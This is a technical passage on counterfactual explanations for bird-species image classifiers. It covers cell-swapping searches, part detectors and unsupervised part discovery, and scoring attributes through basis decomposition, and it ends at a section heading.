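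Vandenhende and colleagues also draw on several distractor photographs of the same class, because a single photograph may hide the decisive part or show the bird in an awkward pose, leaving no good match. But ten photographs would give 49 × 490 = 24,010 candidate swaps for each edit, and running the decision network on all of them is slow.

Computing the matching term first avoids most runs of the decision network. According to the supplement by Vandenhende and colleagues, one dot product takes about 2,000 multiplications, while one run of VGG-16's decision network takes about 120 million. Their program therefore computes the matching term for every candidate, keeps the best-matching tenth and runs the decision network only on those. With ten distractors, this leaves about 2,401 candidates, as many as with one distractor and no filter.

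### Results on birds

Two of the three measures used to compare the methods rely on CUB's keypoints, which are hand-marked points at about the centre of each part. Near-KP is the percentage of swaps in which the exchanged cells contain a keypoint. Same-KP is the percentage in which the query cell and the distractor cell contain the same keypoint, such as the beak, with left and right wings counted as one part. The third measure, the number of edits, is the average number of swaps before the prediction changes.

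The table gives results on CUB with VGG-16, averaged over all the swaps needed to change the prediction. The first row shows Goyal and colleagues' method, and the last shows Vandenhende and colleagues' full method.

| Matching term | Several distractors | Filter | Near-KP | Same-KP | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 54.6% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| yes | no | no | 52.1% | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
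| no | yes | no | 65.6% | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| yes | yes | no | 69.2% | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| yes | yes | yes | 68.5% | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The matching term alone makes the swaps more sensible but less effective, because the search passes over some powerful swaps between different parts. Extra photographs alone supply more powerful cells, so fewer swaps are needed, but most swaps still join different parts. Together they raise Same-KP by more than the sum of their separate gains, presumably because the matching term can help only if one of the photographs contains a good match. The filter then saves most of the running time with little effect on the results.

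Vandenhende and colleagues also tried a stricter matching rule, which sorted the cells into 50 groups by their features and allowed swaps only within a group. It did worse than the softer preference. With one distractor photograph, Same-KP fell from 22.0 to 13.3 per cent, and the average number of edits rose from 6.8 to 9.3.

Vandenhende and colleagues take their words from the first swap alone, so that swap matters most for an explanation in words. Their method's Same-KP on this swap was 39.6 per cent with VGG-16, compared with 17.2 for the method of Goyal and colleagues and 18.1 for SCOUT. With ResNet-50 it was 36.1 per cent, compared with 11.5 and 4.4. The advantage extends to other collections, though dogs are harder. On Stanford Dogs, a collection of 120 breeds, Same-KP over all edits with VGG-16 rose from 3.7 to 16.4 per cent, while the number of edits rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6.

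Same-KP misses some swaps that join the same part, so a score below 40 per cent does not necessarily mean that most swaps joined different parts. A keypoint belongs to only one cell, while a wing may stretch over several. If the search swaps two wing cells and one of them lies next to the cell with the wing's keypoint, the swap counts as a failure. Keypoints near the edge of a cell cause the same problem.

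Nobody has measured how many of the failures are actually good swaps, but one result suggests that a better matching network wouldn't help much. With one distractor photograph, matching with a detector trained on the keypoints gave a Same-KP of 22.2 per cent, and matching with DeepCluster, which had no part labels, gave 22.0. The measure itself, or which parts the photographs show, probably limits the score. A fairer test would outline whole parts and measure how much of each exchanged cell falls within them.

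Vandenhende and colleagues use Near-KP to estimate how often the swapped cells explain the difference between the classes, but it only shows that a cell contains the centre of some part. A swap between two identical bellies would count as a success on both keypoint measures, so the evidence that the part matters has to come from the change in the prediction.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Goyal and colleagues reported that their swaps joined the same keypoint 20 per cent of the time, compared with 8.3 per cent in the later test. Some of the gap may be because they tried distractors with the bird in a similar pose, while Vandenhende and colleagues picked photographs at random.

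### Missing parts and blurred locations

Even the full method sometimes swaps one part for a different one. The supplement shows failures with unusual-looking birds and with photographs in which the decisive part lies outside the frame. Vandenhende and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of the photographs, since the other methods make similar mistakes on them. The comparison between methods is fair, but the search also cannot report that the decisive part is missing. If the query shows no beak and the two species differ mainly in their beaks, the most useful distractor cell has no matching cell in the query. The search still returns its best swap, which a later step will describe in words. Checking which parts are visible, or setting a minimum value for the matching term, could filter out some of these explanations.

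A more general problem is that each cell depends on a wide area of the image, called its receptive field. This area grows from layer to layer because each convolution combines a cell with its neighbours. Pixels near the centre usually have the most influence, but those near the edges can still contribute. Swapping two "beak cells" may therefore also transfer information about the crown or the breast.

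The blur increases the number of edits needed to change the decision. Vandenhende and colleagues first took ResNet-50's cells from the end of the last block of layers. When they moved to an earlier layer in that block, where receptive fields are smaller, the average number of edits on CUB fell from 8.0 to 3.2. For the experiment with words, however, they use the last convolutional layer again, because its simple decision stage makes it easier to break the class weights down into attributes. The words are therefore based on less precise locations than those in the main ResNet-50 results.

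### How far the swaps are faithful

Goyal and colleagues called their explanations faithful by design. Vandenhende and colleagues extend the claim to a search that uses a second network for matching, arguing that this network only guides the search and doesn't affect the class probabilities after a swap.

The claim holds for the change in class because the original decision network computes it. If a sequence of swaps turns "Sacred Kingfisher" into "Stork-billed Kingfisher", the classifier gives that answer for the edited table. Anyone can confirm this by repeating the calculation, a check that a heat map doesn't offer.

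The claim is weaker for a single swap, which is all the words describe. Since the prediction changes only after three or more swaps on average, the first one usually just brings the network closer to a different decision. In a network that averages 49 cells, one swap can replace only a forty-ninth of the average. It is therefore more accurate to call the region "the region whose swap helped most under the search's rules" than "the region that changed the decision".

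Those rules include the matching term, so the second network influences which region people see, though it doesn't change the probabilities. With a single distractor, adding the term raised the number of edits from 5.5 to 6.8, which means that the search passed over swaps that had a stronger effect on the classifier. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for an explanation that people can understand, but the region is no longer simply the one that matters most to the classifier, and a different matching network or value of $\lambda$ could select another.

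The most serious objection is that there may be no photograph that would produce the edited table. Neighbouring VGG-16 cells lie 32 pixels apart and have receptive fields 212 pixels wide, so these fields overlap by about 85 per cent of their width, and the cells' features have to be consistent with each other. A swap replaces one cell with a cell from a photograph of a different bird against a different background, and leaves its neighbours unchanged. The decision network was not trained on such tables, so its response may differ from its response to a real bird with a different beak.

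Goyal and colleagues show composite photographs with the distractor's region pasted into the query, but only as illustrations. The classifier's answer comes from the edited features. Running the whole network on the composite would be a simple extra check, though the pasted edges might affect the result. Generating a realistic photograph with a changed beak would be a stronger test, but only if the generator changes nothing else.

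A swap also replaces all of a cell's features at once, so the change in the classifier's answer can't show whether the explanation should name a beak's colour, length or shape.

### Newer methods for the same kind of network

Two papers from 2025, both by Zhang, Yin and Lee, develop cell swapping further. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* argues that the 2022 method can exchange cells that match each other but have little to do with the bird. It allows swaps only between cells on the bird, and starts with those that a heat map marks as important for the predicted class. With VGG-16 on CUB, the gains over the 2022 method are small: Near-KP rises from 68.5 to 70.3 per cent and Same-KP from 35.3 to 36.5 per cent, while the number of edits falls from 3.9 to 3.8. With ResNet-50, Same-KP drops slightly, from 30.2 to 29.1 per cent.

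The problem may also have been fairly rare on CUB. According to the supplement to the 2022 paper, 99.1 per cent of the cells chosen with VGG-16 were on the bird, though a cell at the bird's edge can contain plenty of background. The scoring may favour the 2025 method, because the CUB keypoints used to score the swaps also guide the method to the bird, which it outlines with Segment Anything, a general program for outlining objects. The method's clearer benefit is speed, since it roughly halved the total computing time in one test with ResNet-50.

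The other method, from Zhang and colleagues, deals with misclassified photographs. It estimates each cell's contribution by dampening the features around it and measuring how far the prediction falls. It then replaces the cell that contributes most with a similar one from 20 correctly classified photographs, and repeats this until the classifier gives the right answer. Comparing the features before and after produces two maps, one of the evidence for the wrong class and one of the evidence for the right class. For a Cactus Wren that the classifier mistook for a roadrunner, the first map highlights the head and the second highlights the feet. This could give a developer two regions to describe in words. Zhang and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and leave transformers to future work.

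### Swapping parts in vision transformers

Vision transformers, now used in much of image recognition, make the location problem worse. A transformer divides the photograph into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention lets each token take in information from all the others. After only a few layers, the token for a patch over the beak can therefore carry information from anywhere in the photograph.

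*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) demonstrates this with a transformer trained to count objects. The experiment replaces a token in a photograph of one object with the token from the same position in a photograph of two. When the token comes from a middle layer, the predicted count changes from 1 to 2, even though that position holds a single object in both photographs. Swapping a late-layer "beak token" between two birds could mislead in the same way. The prediction might change because the token carries information about the whole distractor bird, but the explanation would attribute the change to the beak.

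Swapping earlier causes the opposite problem. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) divided each bird into six regions and replaced one with the same region from a bird of the classifier's second-choice species. It made 1,040 such swaps in two versions of a transformer. In the version with ordinary attention, information from the rest of the original bird mixed into the new part's features during processing, and in 86 per cent of swaps those features favoured the original species.

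In the other version, the network processes each part separately, so no information from the rest of the bird can enter. The new part favoured the original species in only 3 per cent of swaps and the species it came from in 65 per cent. The prediction changed to the new species in 17 per cent of swaps, compared with 6 per cent in the version with ordinary attention. Each part adds its own amount to the class score, so a reader can calculate the effect of a swap beforehand from the explanations of the two photographs. In this test, that calculation gave the right new decision every time, compared with 84 per cent of the time with ordinary attention.

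Tomczyk and colleagues also compared swapping with removal on 60 correctly classified photographs, using a version of the separated model that also scores pairs of parts. Replacing one part changed the prediction to the second-choice species in 14 per cent of cases, while removing one changed it in only 2 per cent. The breast and belly region was the most effective, changing the prediction in 60 per cent of cases. In one example, giving a Brewer's Blackbird the wing of a Red-winged Blackbird, which has a red shoulder patch, changed the prediction to Red-winged Blackbird.

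The separation lowers accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 92.6 per cent with ordinary attention to 91.9. But it has to be part of the classifier's design and training, so it can't make the swaps in an existing transformer more reliable. The regions are also larger than single cells, and a program finds them without part names, so a region such as "breast and belly" still has to be matched to the vocabulary.

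## Giving the region a part name

The search for a decisive region returns a position in the 7 by 7 grid, such as the fifth cell of the second row. Naming that position "beak" requires a program that can find the beak in the photograph. Vandenhende and colleagues train a detector on CUB's keypoints. Other researchers let a network divide birds into parts without part labels, and a person then names the parts.

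### A detector trained on keypoints

The detector is a ResNet-50 with one extra layer that scores each grid cell for each part. To make its training data, Vandenhende and colleagues lay the grid over each photograph and record which keypoints fall in each cell. Each cell is 32 by 32 pixels, so a beak keypoint 140 pixels from the left edge and 50 from the top belongs to the fifth cell of the second row.

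The detector learns only from cells that contain at least one keypoint. On such cells in the validation photographs, it reached a mean average precision of 92.3 out of 100. Average precision for beaks is 100 if every cell with a beak gets a higher beak score than every cell without one, and it falls as cells without beaks move up the ranking. Mean average precision averages this measure over all parts.

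That is a high score, but it covers only some of the grid. CUB marks at most 15 points on a bird, so at least 34 of the 49 cells contain none, and the detector was neither trained nor tested on those. Many of them show background, but others may show the middle of a wing or the end of a tail, and the search can select them. In the main ResNet-50 results on CUB, about 28 per cent of first swaps failed the test for containing a keypoint. The experiment with words uses a later layer, so its share may differ. Because the detector was trained only on cells with marked points, it has presumably not learned to output "no part here" and will rank bird parts even for a cell full of leaves.

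### Keeping three parts per cell

For each cell, Vandenhende and colleagues keep the three parts with the highest scores. On a small bird, one cell can cover the beak, the forehead and an eye. If the detector passed on only "forehead" in the kingfisher example, the explanation could not include the colour of the beak, even if that colour mattered to the decision. Keeping three parts also helps when the detector ranks the right part second.

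The drawback is that the rule keeps three parts even if the cell shows only belly. Each extra part adds its own attributes, and the scoring step may select one of them. In CUB's full list, the beak has 27 attributes and the forehead and crown have 15 each, so keeping all three parts raises the number of candidates from 27 to 57. The detector therefore only narrows the parts to three, and the scoring step determines the final part when it selects an attribute.

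Listing three parts per cell can also make a bad swap look valid. The scoring step compares an attribute's contribution in the query cell with its contribution in the distractor cell, which makes sense only if both cells show the same part. Suppose the detector returns beak, forehead and eye for the query cell, and nape, crown and forehead for the distractor cell. Both lists include the forehead, but the swap mostly replaced a beak with a nape. Requiring the same part at the top of both lists would catch this case. A minimum score for each part would also help, because a plain belly cell could then list only the belly.

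### Why the bird classifier can't supply the parts

It would be simpler to do without a separate detector and read the parts from the classifier's own features. That works only if the features of all beaks resemble each other more than they resemble those of wings or bellies. Vandenhende and colleagues tested this for several networks:

1. They computed the features of the cells in all photographs and used K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort them into $K$ groups with similar features.
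2. They labelled each group with the part whose keypoint was most common in it.
3. They counted how often a cell contained the part that its group was labelled with.

| Network | Training | $K$ = 15 | $K$ = 50 | $K$ = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird classifier | CUB species labels | 18.0% | 19.3% | 21.6% |
| MoCo | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 33.8% | 44.1% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet classifier | ImageNet class labels | 42.0% | 49.5% | 57.1% |
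| SwAV | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 45.3% | 54.2% | 62.6% |
| DeepCluster | ImageNet photographs, no labels | 45.3% | 54.9% | 63.5% |

The bird classifier scored lowest by a wide margin, at 19.3 per cent. That may be little better than chance, because even a meaningless group gets the label of its most common part, which is sometimes correct. The networks that grouped parts better also produced more swaps between matching parts when they guided the search.

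Vandenhende and colleagues blame the classifier's training to tell beaks apart. If two species differ mainly in their beaks, training pushes the features of those beaks apart and doesn't reward the network for keeping what all beaks have in common. The problem may also arise because a network that averages its cells applies the same class weights to every cell, so a belly cell that carries the features of its species raises the right score just as a beak cell does. In *PDiscoNet*, Van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem in networks that classify each part with the same weights, which may encourage all parts of an object to have similar features.

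Class labels alone don't seem to cause the poor grouping, since the ImageNet classifier learned from labels and grouped parts better than MoCo, which used no labels. But most ImageNet classes differ far more than two species of sparrow do. The bird classifier started from ImageNet training, so learning to tell species apart probably undid much of the grouping.

DeepCluster's groups are good enough to guide a search but not to name parts. With 50 groups, the part label was wrong for 45 per cent of cells, and the labels came from CUB's keypoints.

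### Discovering parts without part labels

Another line of research trains a network to find parts while it learns to classify. Besides the usual features, the network learns $K$ lists of numbers, $p_1$ to $p_K$, one for each part, and usually one more for the background. It compares the features $f(i)$ of each cell with these lists and gives the cell a share in each part. In PDiscoNet, the share of part $k$ is

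$$a_k(i) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f(i) - p_k \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_l \exp\left(-\lVert f(i) - p_l \rVert^2\right)}$$

so a cell belongs mostly to the part whose list is closest to its features. The network then pools the features of each part and predicts the species from them. Because every cell gets a share, including those on the background, this approach avoids the keypoint detector's gaps.

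A network trained only on species labels may learn parts that don't match anatomy, so researchers add assumptions about what parts are like. Huang and Li (2020), in *Interpretable and Accurate Fine-grained Recognition via Region Grouping*, assume that a part is either clearly present in a photograph or clearly absent. For example, a bird's head appears in most photographs, and its legs in only some. In a test on faces, this assumption cut the error in locating the eyes, nose and mouth from 12.3 to 8.4 per cent. On CUB, however, their network's parts included "beak/legs" and "wings/tail". Such a part may help the network recognise species, but a sentence about "the colour of the beak or legs" would explain its decision poorly.

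Van der Klis and colleagues also assume that parts are compact, differ from each other and stay the same when the image is shifted or rotated. During training, their network drops whole parts at random, which stops it from relying on the head alone. They expect that a person could name each part after looking at a few images.

Requiring each part to be compact suits birds, but a plant can have many leaves and flowers as well as long, thin stems. *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces this requirement with a penalty on the boundaries between parts, which allows a part to have any size and to consist of several pieces. The looser rule is workable because the method starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer that has already learned useful features from unlabelled images.

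The table compares these methods on CUB with 16 parts. To compute the keypoint error, researchers fit a formula that predicts the keypoints from the centres of the discovered parts, then measure how far off its predictions are, as a percentage of the bird's size. Agreement is the adjusted Rand index between the discovered parts and the marked ones, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 100 for a perfect match.

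| Method | Keypoint error | Agreement | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Li | 12.60% | 21.10 | 85.93% |
| PDiscoNet | 7.67% | 38.05 | 87.49% |
| PDiscoNet with DINOv2 | 5.95% | 43.41 | 84.04% |
| PDiscoFormer | 5.74% | 55.83 | 88.72% |

The third row shows how much of the improvement comes from the better starting network and how much from the looser rule. Most of the drop in keypoint error between PDiscoNet and PDiscoFormer comes from DINOv2, while most of the gain in agreement comes from the changes in PDiscoFormer.

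These methods number their parts but don't name them. In their 2026 paper on leakage, Aniraj and colleagues name a discovered part by counting how often it coincides with each part marked by a keypoint. Where there are no keypoints, someone has to look at the parts' outlines and choose names. An explanation can use the same name for several discovered parts, but a discovered part with two names is a problem.

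The same paper makes the parts match named body parts more closely by training the network to predict attributes instead of species. Parts that match beaks and wings help the network recognise a hooked beak or a striped wing. Agreement with seven broad body parts reached 73.9, compared with 47.8 for PDiscoFormer. Attribute training alone reached only 50.3, and the rest of the gain required a second stage that processes each part separately. The method also needs attribute labels, so it saves less labelling work than the earlier ones.

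### Which attributes belong to which part

Once the region has a part name, a table has to list that part's attributes. Aniraj and colleagues assign 248 of CUB's 312 attributes to seven parts.

| Part | Attributes | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 112 | colour, length and shape of the beak; colour of the crown, eye, forehead, nape and throat; head pattern |
| Tail | 40 | colour from above and below, pattern, shape |
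| Wing | 24 | colour, pattern, shape |
| Back | 19 | colour, pattern |
| Belly | 19 | colour, pattern |
| Breast | 19 | colour, pattern |
| Leg | 15 | colour |

The other 64 attributes, such as size and main colour, describe the whole bird or a large area of it. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of parts, but it limits what an explanation can mention. If a classifier told the two kingfishers apart by their size, an explanation built from this table would have to name something else.

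The seven parts are also too broad for the kingfisher example, because the beak and the forehead both count as "head". Finding the head is easier than finding the beak, but it leaves 112 candidates for the scoring step. Finer parts reduce that number, but some attributes then don't clearly belong to any part. For example, "masked" and "eyebrow" are head patterns, but CUB has no keypoint for the whole head, only for features such as the crown and eyes.

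Any table that assigns attributes to parts involves some arbitrary choices. For a collection of celebrity faces, Aniraj and colleagues put "rosy cheeks" under "mouth / jaw". In medical images a fixed table may not work at all, since a fracture can occur in any bone.

### Asking a general-purpose model

A vision-language model answers written questions about images, so it might name a part without training on keypoints. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-weight models on the Bio-VQA benchmark. For one task, they drew markers on several body parts in each CUB photograph and asked which part a particular marker was on. The wrong options included a part whose marker had the same colour but a different shape, and one whose marker had the same shape but a different colour, so a model had to use both colour and shape to find the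 right marker.

| Question | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Which body part is marked? | 43.8% | 65.4% |
| What is, for example, the beak's colour? | 57.1% | 64.6% |
| Which of these parts are visible? | 25.7% | 41.5% |

With five options, guessing would get about 20 per cent of the marked parts right. The low score for visible parts matters because an explanation depends on recognising when the decisive part is hidden, and these models would often get that wrong.

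As in the clustering test, models that were good at recognising species were not always good at recognising parts. Molmo2-8B was the best at naming marked parts, ahead of models more than four times its size, probably because its training included pointing at things in images. But it came 15th at naming the birds. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was second at naming birds and 12th on the questions about body parts.

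The models were especially bad at telling left from right. Even when they identified the correct part, 17 of the 18 did no better than chance at choosing the side. This error need not affect a verbal explanation, because "striped wing" fits either wing. The scores may therefore understate how useful the models would be for explaining a classifier's decision.

Rayeed and colleagues didn't test proprietary models or let the models reason step by step, so the strongest current systems may do much better. They also don't report a human score, and the CUB labels they used as correct answers contain errors. Still, for birds, a detector trained on keypoints seems safer. General models are more attractive for objects without keypoints, but someone would have to check a sample of their answers first.

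### Outlining a part from its name

A program can search the photograph for each part by name and check which outline covers the cell, instead of asking what a region shows. SAM 3, a model from Meta, outlines everything in an image that matches a phrase such as "soccer player". *SAM3-I* (2025) reports that SAM 3 accepts only short noun phrases, which is enough for "beak" or "wing". According to the model card in *SAM 3* (2025), the model benefits from extra training in niche domains, and bird anatomy may well be one.

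Surface patterns can also cause SAM 3 to outline the wrong object. One test image in *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) showed a toy bird with tiger-like stripes. Given the phrase "toy tiger", SAM 3 outlined the bird when it should have found nothing. A program that used SAM 3 as a tool and zoomed in to check the outline also failed. If a bird's beak is out of view, SAM 3 might similarly respond to "beak" by outlining something that only looks like one.

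*FlexPart* (2026) uses text to find parts of 3D objects at several levels of detail. Its test set describes each region by location and shape as well as by name. Such descriptions may also be useful for photographs, since "the pale patch under the base of the beak" is more precise than any single part name.

### Where part names run out

Vandenhende and colleagues also used iNaturalist-2021, a dataset covering 10,000 species. They hired people to mark keypoints on 2,060 of its bird photographs but didn't attempt this for other groups. They note that fungi have no identifiable parts. A mushroom has a cap and a stem, but a fungus that grows as a crust on dead wood has neither. Plants, insects and mammals have parts, but each group is too varied for one set of keypoints to fit all its members.

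The search for a region doesn't depend on part names, so an explanation can show two regions side by side even when no names are available for them. Vandenhende and colleagues show plausible swaps for mammals, insects and fish, but report no scores for these swaps.

Parts are also harder to discover when a collection mixes very different things. Huang and Li found many failures on an earlier iNaturalist collection of more than 5,000 species, from mammals to plants. They suspect that one assumption about how often parts appear can't fit all of these species. PartImageNet is a similar challenge because it includes birds, snakes and aeroplanes. With 50 discovered parts, agreement rose from 14.2 for PDiscoNet to 62.2 for PDiscoFormer, but a measure of how much a discovered part reveals about the marked one rose only from 41.5 to 46.3 out of 100.

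Naming parts becomes possible again with narrower groups. Mammals share no practical set of keypoints, but the dog collection has 24 marked parts. PartImageNet sorts its 158 classes into 11 groups and gives each group between two and five parts. A program could identify the group first and then use that group's list. This works as long as the two classes being compared belong to the same group. If a classifier is choosing between a snake and a lizard, the decisive difference may be that only the lizard has legs, and a list of part-attributes has no entry for a missing part unless someone adds it.

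## Scoring which attribute of the part mattered

Once a cell has a part name such as "beak", the explanation still needs one of that part's attributes, such as "hooked", "long" or "orange". The choice has to depend on the classifier's weights as well as on the photograph, because naming the attribute whose detector scores highest would describe the bird without explaining the classifier's decision.

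Vandenhende and colleagues take their scoring method from earlier work on scene classifiers, which label photographs as living rooms, airports and so on. In *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrite the weights of a class as a sum of named vectors.

### Splitting a class score into named concepts

The method is simplest for a network like ResNet-50, where a class score is a weighted sum of averaged features. The weights of a class form a vector with one number per feature. A linear detector for "sofa" also computes a weighted sum of features, so its weights form a vector of the same length, and one can compare the two directly. The procedure has four steps:

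1. Train a linear detector for each concept. Zhou and colleagues used Broden, a collection of images in which people have outlined objects and their parts. Each detector learns to tell from a single cell's features whether its concept appears there.
2. Turn the detector's weights into a concept vector by subtracting their mean and scaling the result to length 1. Otherwise the size of the vector would depend on accidents of training.
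3. Pick the concept vector that comes closest to the class's weights when multiplied by some positive number.
4. Add the concept that most reduces the remaining error, and refit all the multipliers. Repeat this until the list has a few concepts.

The result is

$$w^c = \sum_t \beta_t^c \, q_t + r^c, \qquad \beta_t^c > 0$$

where $w^c$ is the weight vector of class $c$, $q_t$ is the vector for concept $t$, and $\beta_t^c$ is its multiplier, or coefficient. The residual $r^c$ is the part of the weights that the chosen concepts can't reproduce. The fitting uses least squares, which means that it makes the length of $r^c$ as small as possible.

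Multiplying both sides by the photograph's average features, $\bar f$, splits the class score in the same way (again leaving aside a constant for each class):

$$S_c = \sum_t \beta_t^c \, (q_t \cdot \bar f) + r^c \cdot \bar f$$

Suppose a classifier uses three features: redness, length and one with no name. A class has the weights (3, 1, 2), and the vocabulary contains "red", with the vector (1, 0, 0), and "long", with the vector (0, 1, 0). The search picks "red" first, because that leaves a residual of length 2.2, while "long" would leave 3.6. It then adds "long", which leaves the residual (0, 0, 2). If a photograph has the average features (2, 1, 3), "red" contributes 6 to the score, "long" contributes 1 and the residual contributes 6. The explanation would attribute 46 per cent of the score to "red" and 8 per cent to "long", and leave the other 46 per cent unnamed.

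The terms always add up to the class score because the residual includes everything not explained by the names. Each term also has its own heat map, because the averaging is done cell by cell. For networks with a more complicated decision stage, Zhou and colleagues replace the class weights with the rate at which the class score changes with each feature. These rates depend on the photograph, so each photograph needs its own decomposition.

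Zhou and colleagues dropped concepts with fewer than ten images, which left 660 concepts from about 30,000 images. The explanations sometimes exposed odd reasoning. In one photograph, "airplane" contributed to VGG-16's correct answer, "crosswalk", and in another, "sofa" contributed to "market". A single heat map would have shown where this evidence was, but not that it matched the network's evidence for aeroplanes or sofas.

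### The share without a name

In Zhou and colleagues' opening example, a network labels a photograph "topiary garden". The decomposition attributes 21.0 per cent of the score to "hedge", 7.6 to "palm", 6.6 to "tail", 5.7 to "brush", 5.2 to "sculpture", 4.5 to "sheep" and 3.4 to "flower", leaving a residual of 46.0 per cent. The animal terms presumably appear because gardeners clip hedges into animals. For a "living room", the largest named terms are "wall" (24.8 per cent), "sofa" (9.3) and "table" (6.3), and the residual is 40.2 per cent.

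An explanation that named only the top concept would attribute the topiary garden classification to the hedge, which accounts for about a fifth of the score. The unnamed share, or residual, is more than twice as large. Both examples also have smaller residuals than average, since the mean was 65.9 per cent with ResNet-50 and all 660 concepts. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their vocabulary. They warn that even a vast vocabulary might not eliminate the residual, because a decision may depend on features that match no human concept.

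The bird explanations probably leave out more. Their vocabulary has 77 part-attributes, and only those of the detected parts enter the decomposition. ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 features, so a couple of dozen attribute vectors can reproduce only a small part of the possible weight vectors. Vandenhende and colleagues don't report the residuals. "The colour of the beak mattered most" therefore means that beak colour scored highest among the listed attributes of the detected parts. It might still account for very little of the decision, and printing the residual next to the attribute would show whether it does.

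A small residual wouldn't show that the words explain the class either. The smaller ResNet-18 has only 512 features in its last layer, so a weighted sum of 660 concept vectors could reproduce almost any class's weights, whatever the words meant, if the coefficients could be positive or negative. Keeping the list short and the coefficients positive partly guards against this. One could also repeat the decomposition with the same number of random vectors and see how much larger the residual becomes.

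There is some evidence that named concepts explain a prediction better than random directions but miss part of what it depends on. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, point out that a network may hardly respond to directions learned from human annotations. They instead search for the directions on which a prediction depends most, which have no names. To compare methods, they split an explanation into components, removed the image patches that each component rated most important and measured how quickly the class score fell. On seven scene classes, their directions scored 2.16, the named concepts of Zhou and colleagues 2.57 and random directions 3.23, where lower is better. The error bars were as large as 0.40, so the gap between the named concepts and the unnamed directions is somewhat uncertain.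 Someone would also have to work out what the unnamed directions mean before using them in a written explanation.

### Scoring the attributes of a swapped cell

To apply the method to birds, Vandenhende and colleagues first train a linear detector for each of the 77 part-attributes on the bird classifier's features, so the concept vectors lie in the same space as the class weights. These detectors learn from features averaged over the whole photograph, whereas Zhou and colleagues' detectors learn from outlined regions.

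The search for a decisive region identifies a cell in the query and a cell in the distractor to replace it. For each attribute $t$ of the detected parts, the method computes an importance score $s_t$ for the query cell and $s'_t$ for the distractor cell, then ranks the attributes by $s'_t - s_t$. A large positive difference means the attribute contributes more to the distractor's class after the swap than it did to the query's class before.

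The paper doesn't give a formula for the scores. On one reading of the main text, each score is the class's coefficient for the attribute multiplied by the cell's response to it:

$$s_t = \beta_t^c \, (q_t \cdot f(I)_i), \qquad s'_t = \beta_t^{c'} \, (q_t \cdot f(I')_j)$$

where $f(I)_i$ holds the features of the query cell and $f(I')_j$ those of the distractor cell. The table works through this reading with invented numbers for two beak attributes.

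| | Long beak | Orange beak |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for the query's class | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Response of the query cell | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Score $s$ | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Coefficient for the distractor's class | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Response of the distractor cell | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Score $s'$ | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Difference $s' - s$ | 0.16 | 0.70 |

Both beaks are long, and length has some weight for both classes, so the difference for "long beak" is small. Only the distractor's beak is orange, and colour has a lot of weight for its class. The difference for "orange beak" is therefore larger, so the explanation given to the user is to add orange to the beak.

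Vandenhende and colleagues word their explanations this way. In one example, the wings of the two birds differ in both colour and pattern, and the explanation reads "Add striped pattern to the wing." Another reads "Remove brown color from the crown." Removals are a little puzzling, because the paper describes selecting positive differences, and an attribute that the query has and the distractor lacks would normally get a negative one. Five of the nine further examples in the supplement are also removals, so the program presumably uses large negative differences as well.

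### Attributes that the swap didn't change

On this reading, the score can rank an attribute highly even if the swap didn't change it. The invented example could include a third attribute, "hooked beak", to which both cells respond with 1.0. If its coefficient is 0.1 for the query's class and 0.9 for the distractor's class, the difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80, which is higher than for "orange beak". But the swap replaced one hooked beak with an equally hooked one, so the hook can't have moved the classifier towards the other class.

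The formula for how a swap changes the gap between the two class scores suggests a better one. In terms of weights and features, that change is

$$\Delta (S_{c'} - S_c) = \frac{1}{N} \, (w^{c'} - w^c) \cdot \left( f(I')_j - f(I)_i \right)$$

Replacing both weight vectors with their decompositions gives each attribute the term

$$\frac{1}{N} \left( \beta_t^{c'} - \beta_t^c \right) \left( q_t \cdot f(I')_j - q_t \cdot f(I)_i \right)$$

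plus a term for the residuals. An attribute now needs both a difference in the classes' coefficients and a difference between the cells. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, "orange beak" gets 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, "long beak" gets 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and "hooked beak" gets 0. The formula also shows what share of the swap's effect an attribute accounts for. If the whole change were 2.0 on this scale, orange would explain about a quarter of it.

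In the supplement, Vandenhende and colleagues describe the calculation differently from the main text. They write that they run the decomposition on the query's features and on the edited features, which suggests they use all 49 cells and not just the swapped one. This can change which attribute ranks first. Suppose the other 48 cells respond to "long beak" with 0.5 on average, perhaps because information about the beak has leaked into them, and don't respond to "orange beak" at all. The swap doesn't change these responses, but the coefficient for length rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which adds 48 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.4 to the difference for "long beak". Before dividing by 49, the totals are 2.56 for "long beak" and 0.70 for "orange beak", so "long beak" now ranks first because of cells that weren't edited. With the formula based on the gap between class scores, the unchanged cells cancel out and both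 readings produce the same ranking.

The main text and the supplement also differ on which attributes can compete. In the main text, they are the attributes of the part detected in the query cell, whereas in the supplement they are those of any part detected in either cell, which could be up to six parts at three per cell. If the search has swapped a beak for a nape, the beak attributes respond in the query cell but probably not in the distractor cell. The result may be an instruction to remove the hooked shape from the beak, even if the two species have identical beaks.

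### Testing the top attribute against the labels

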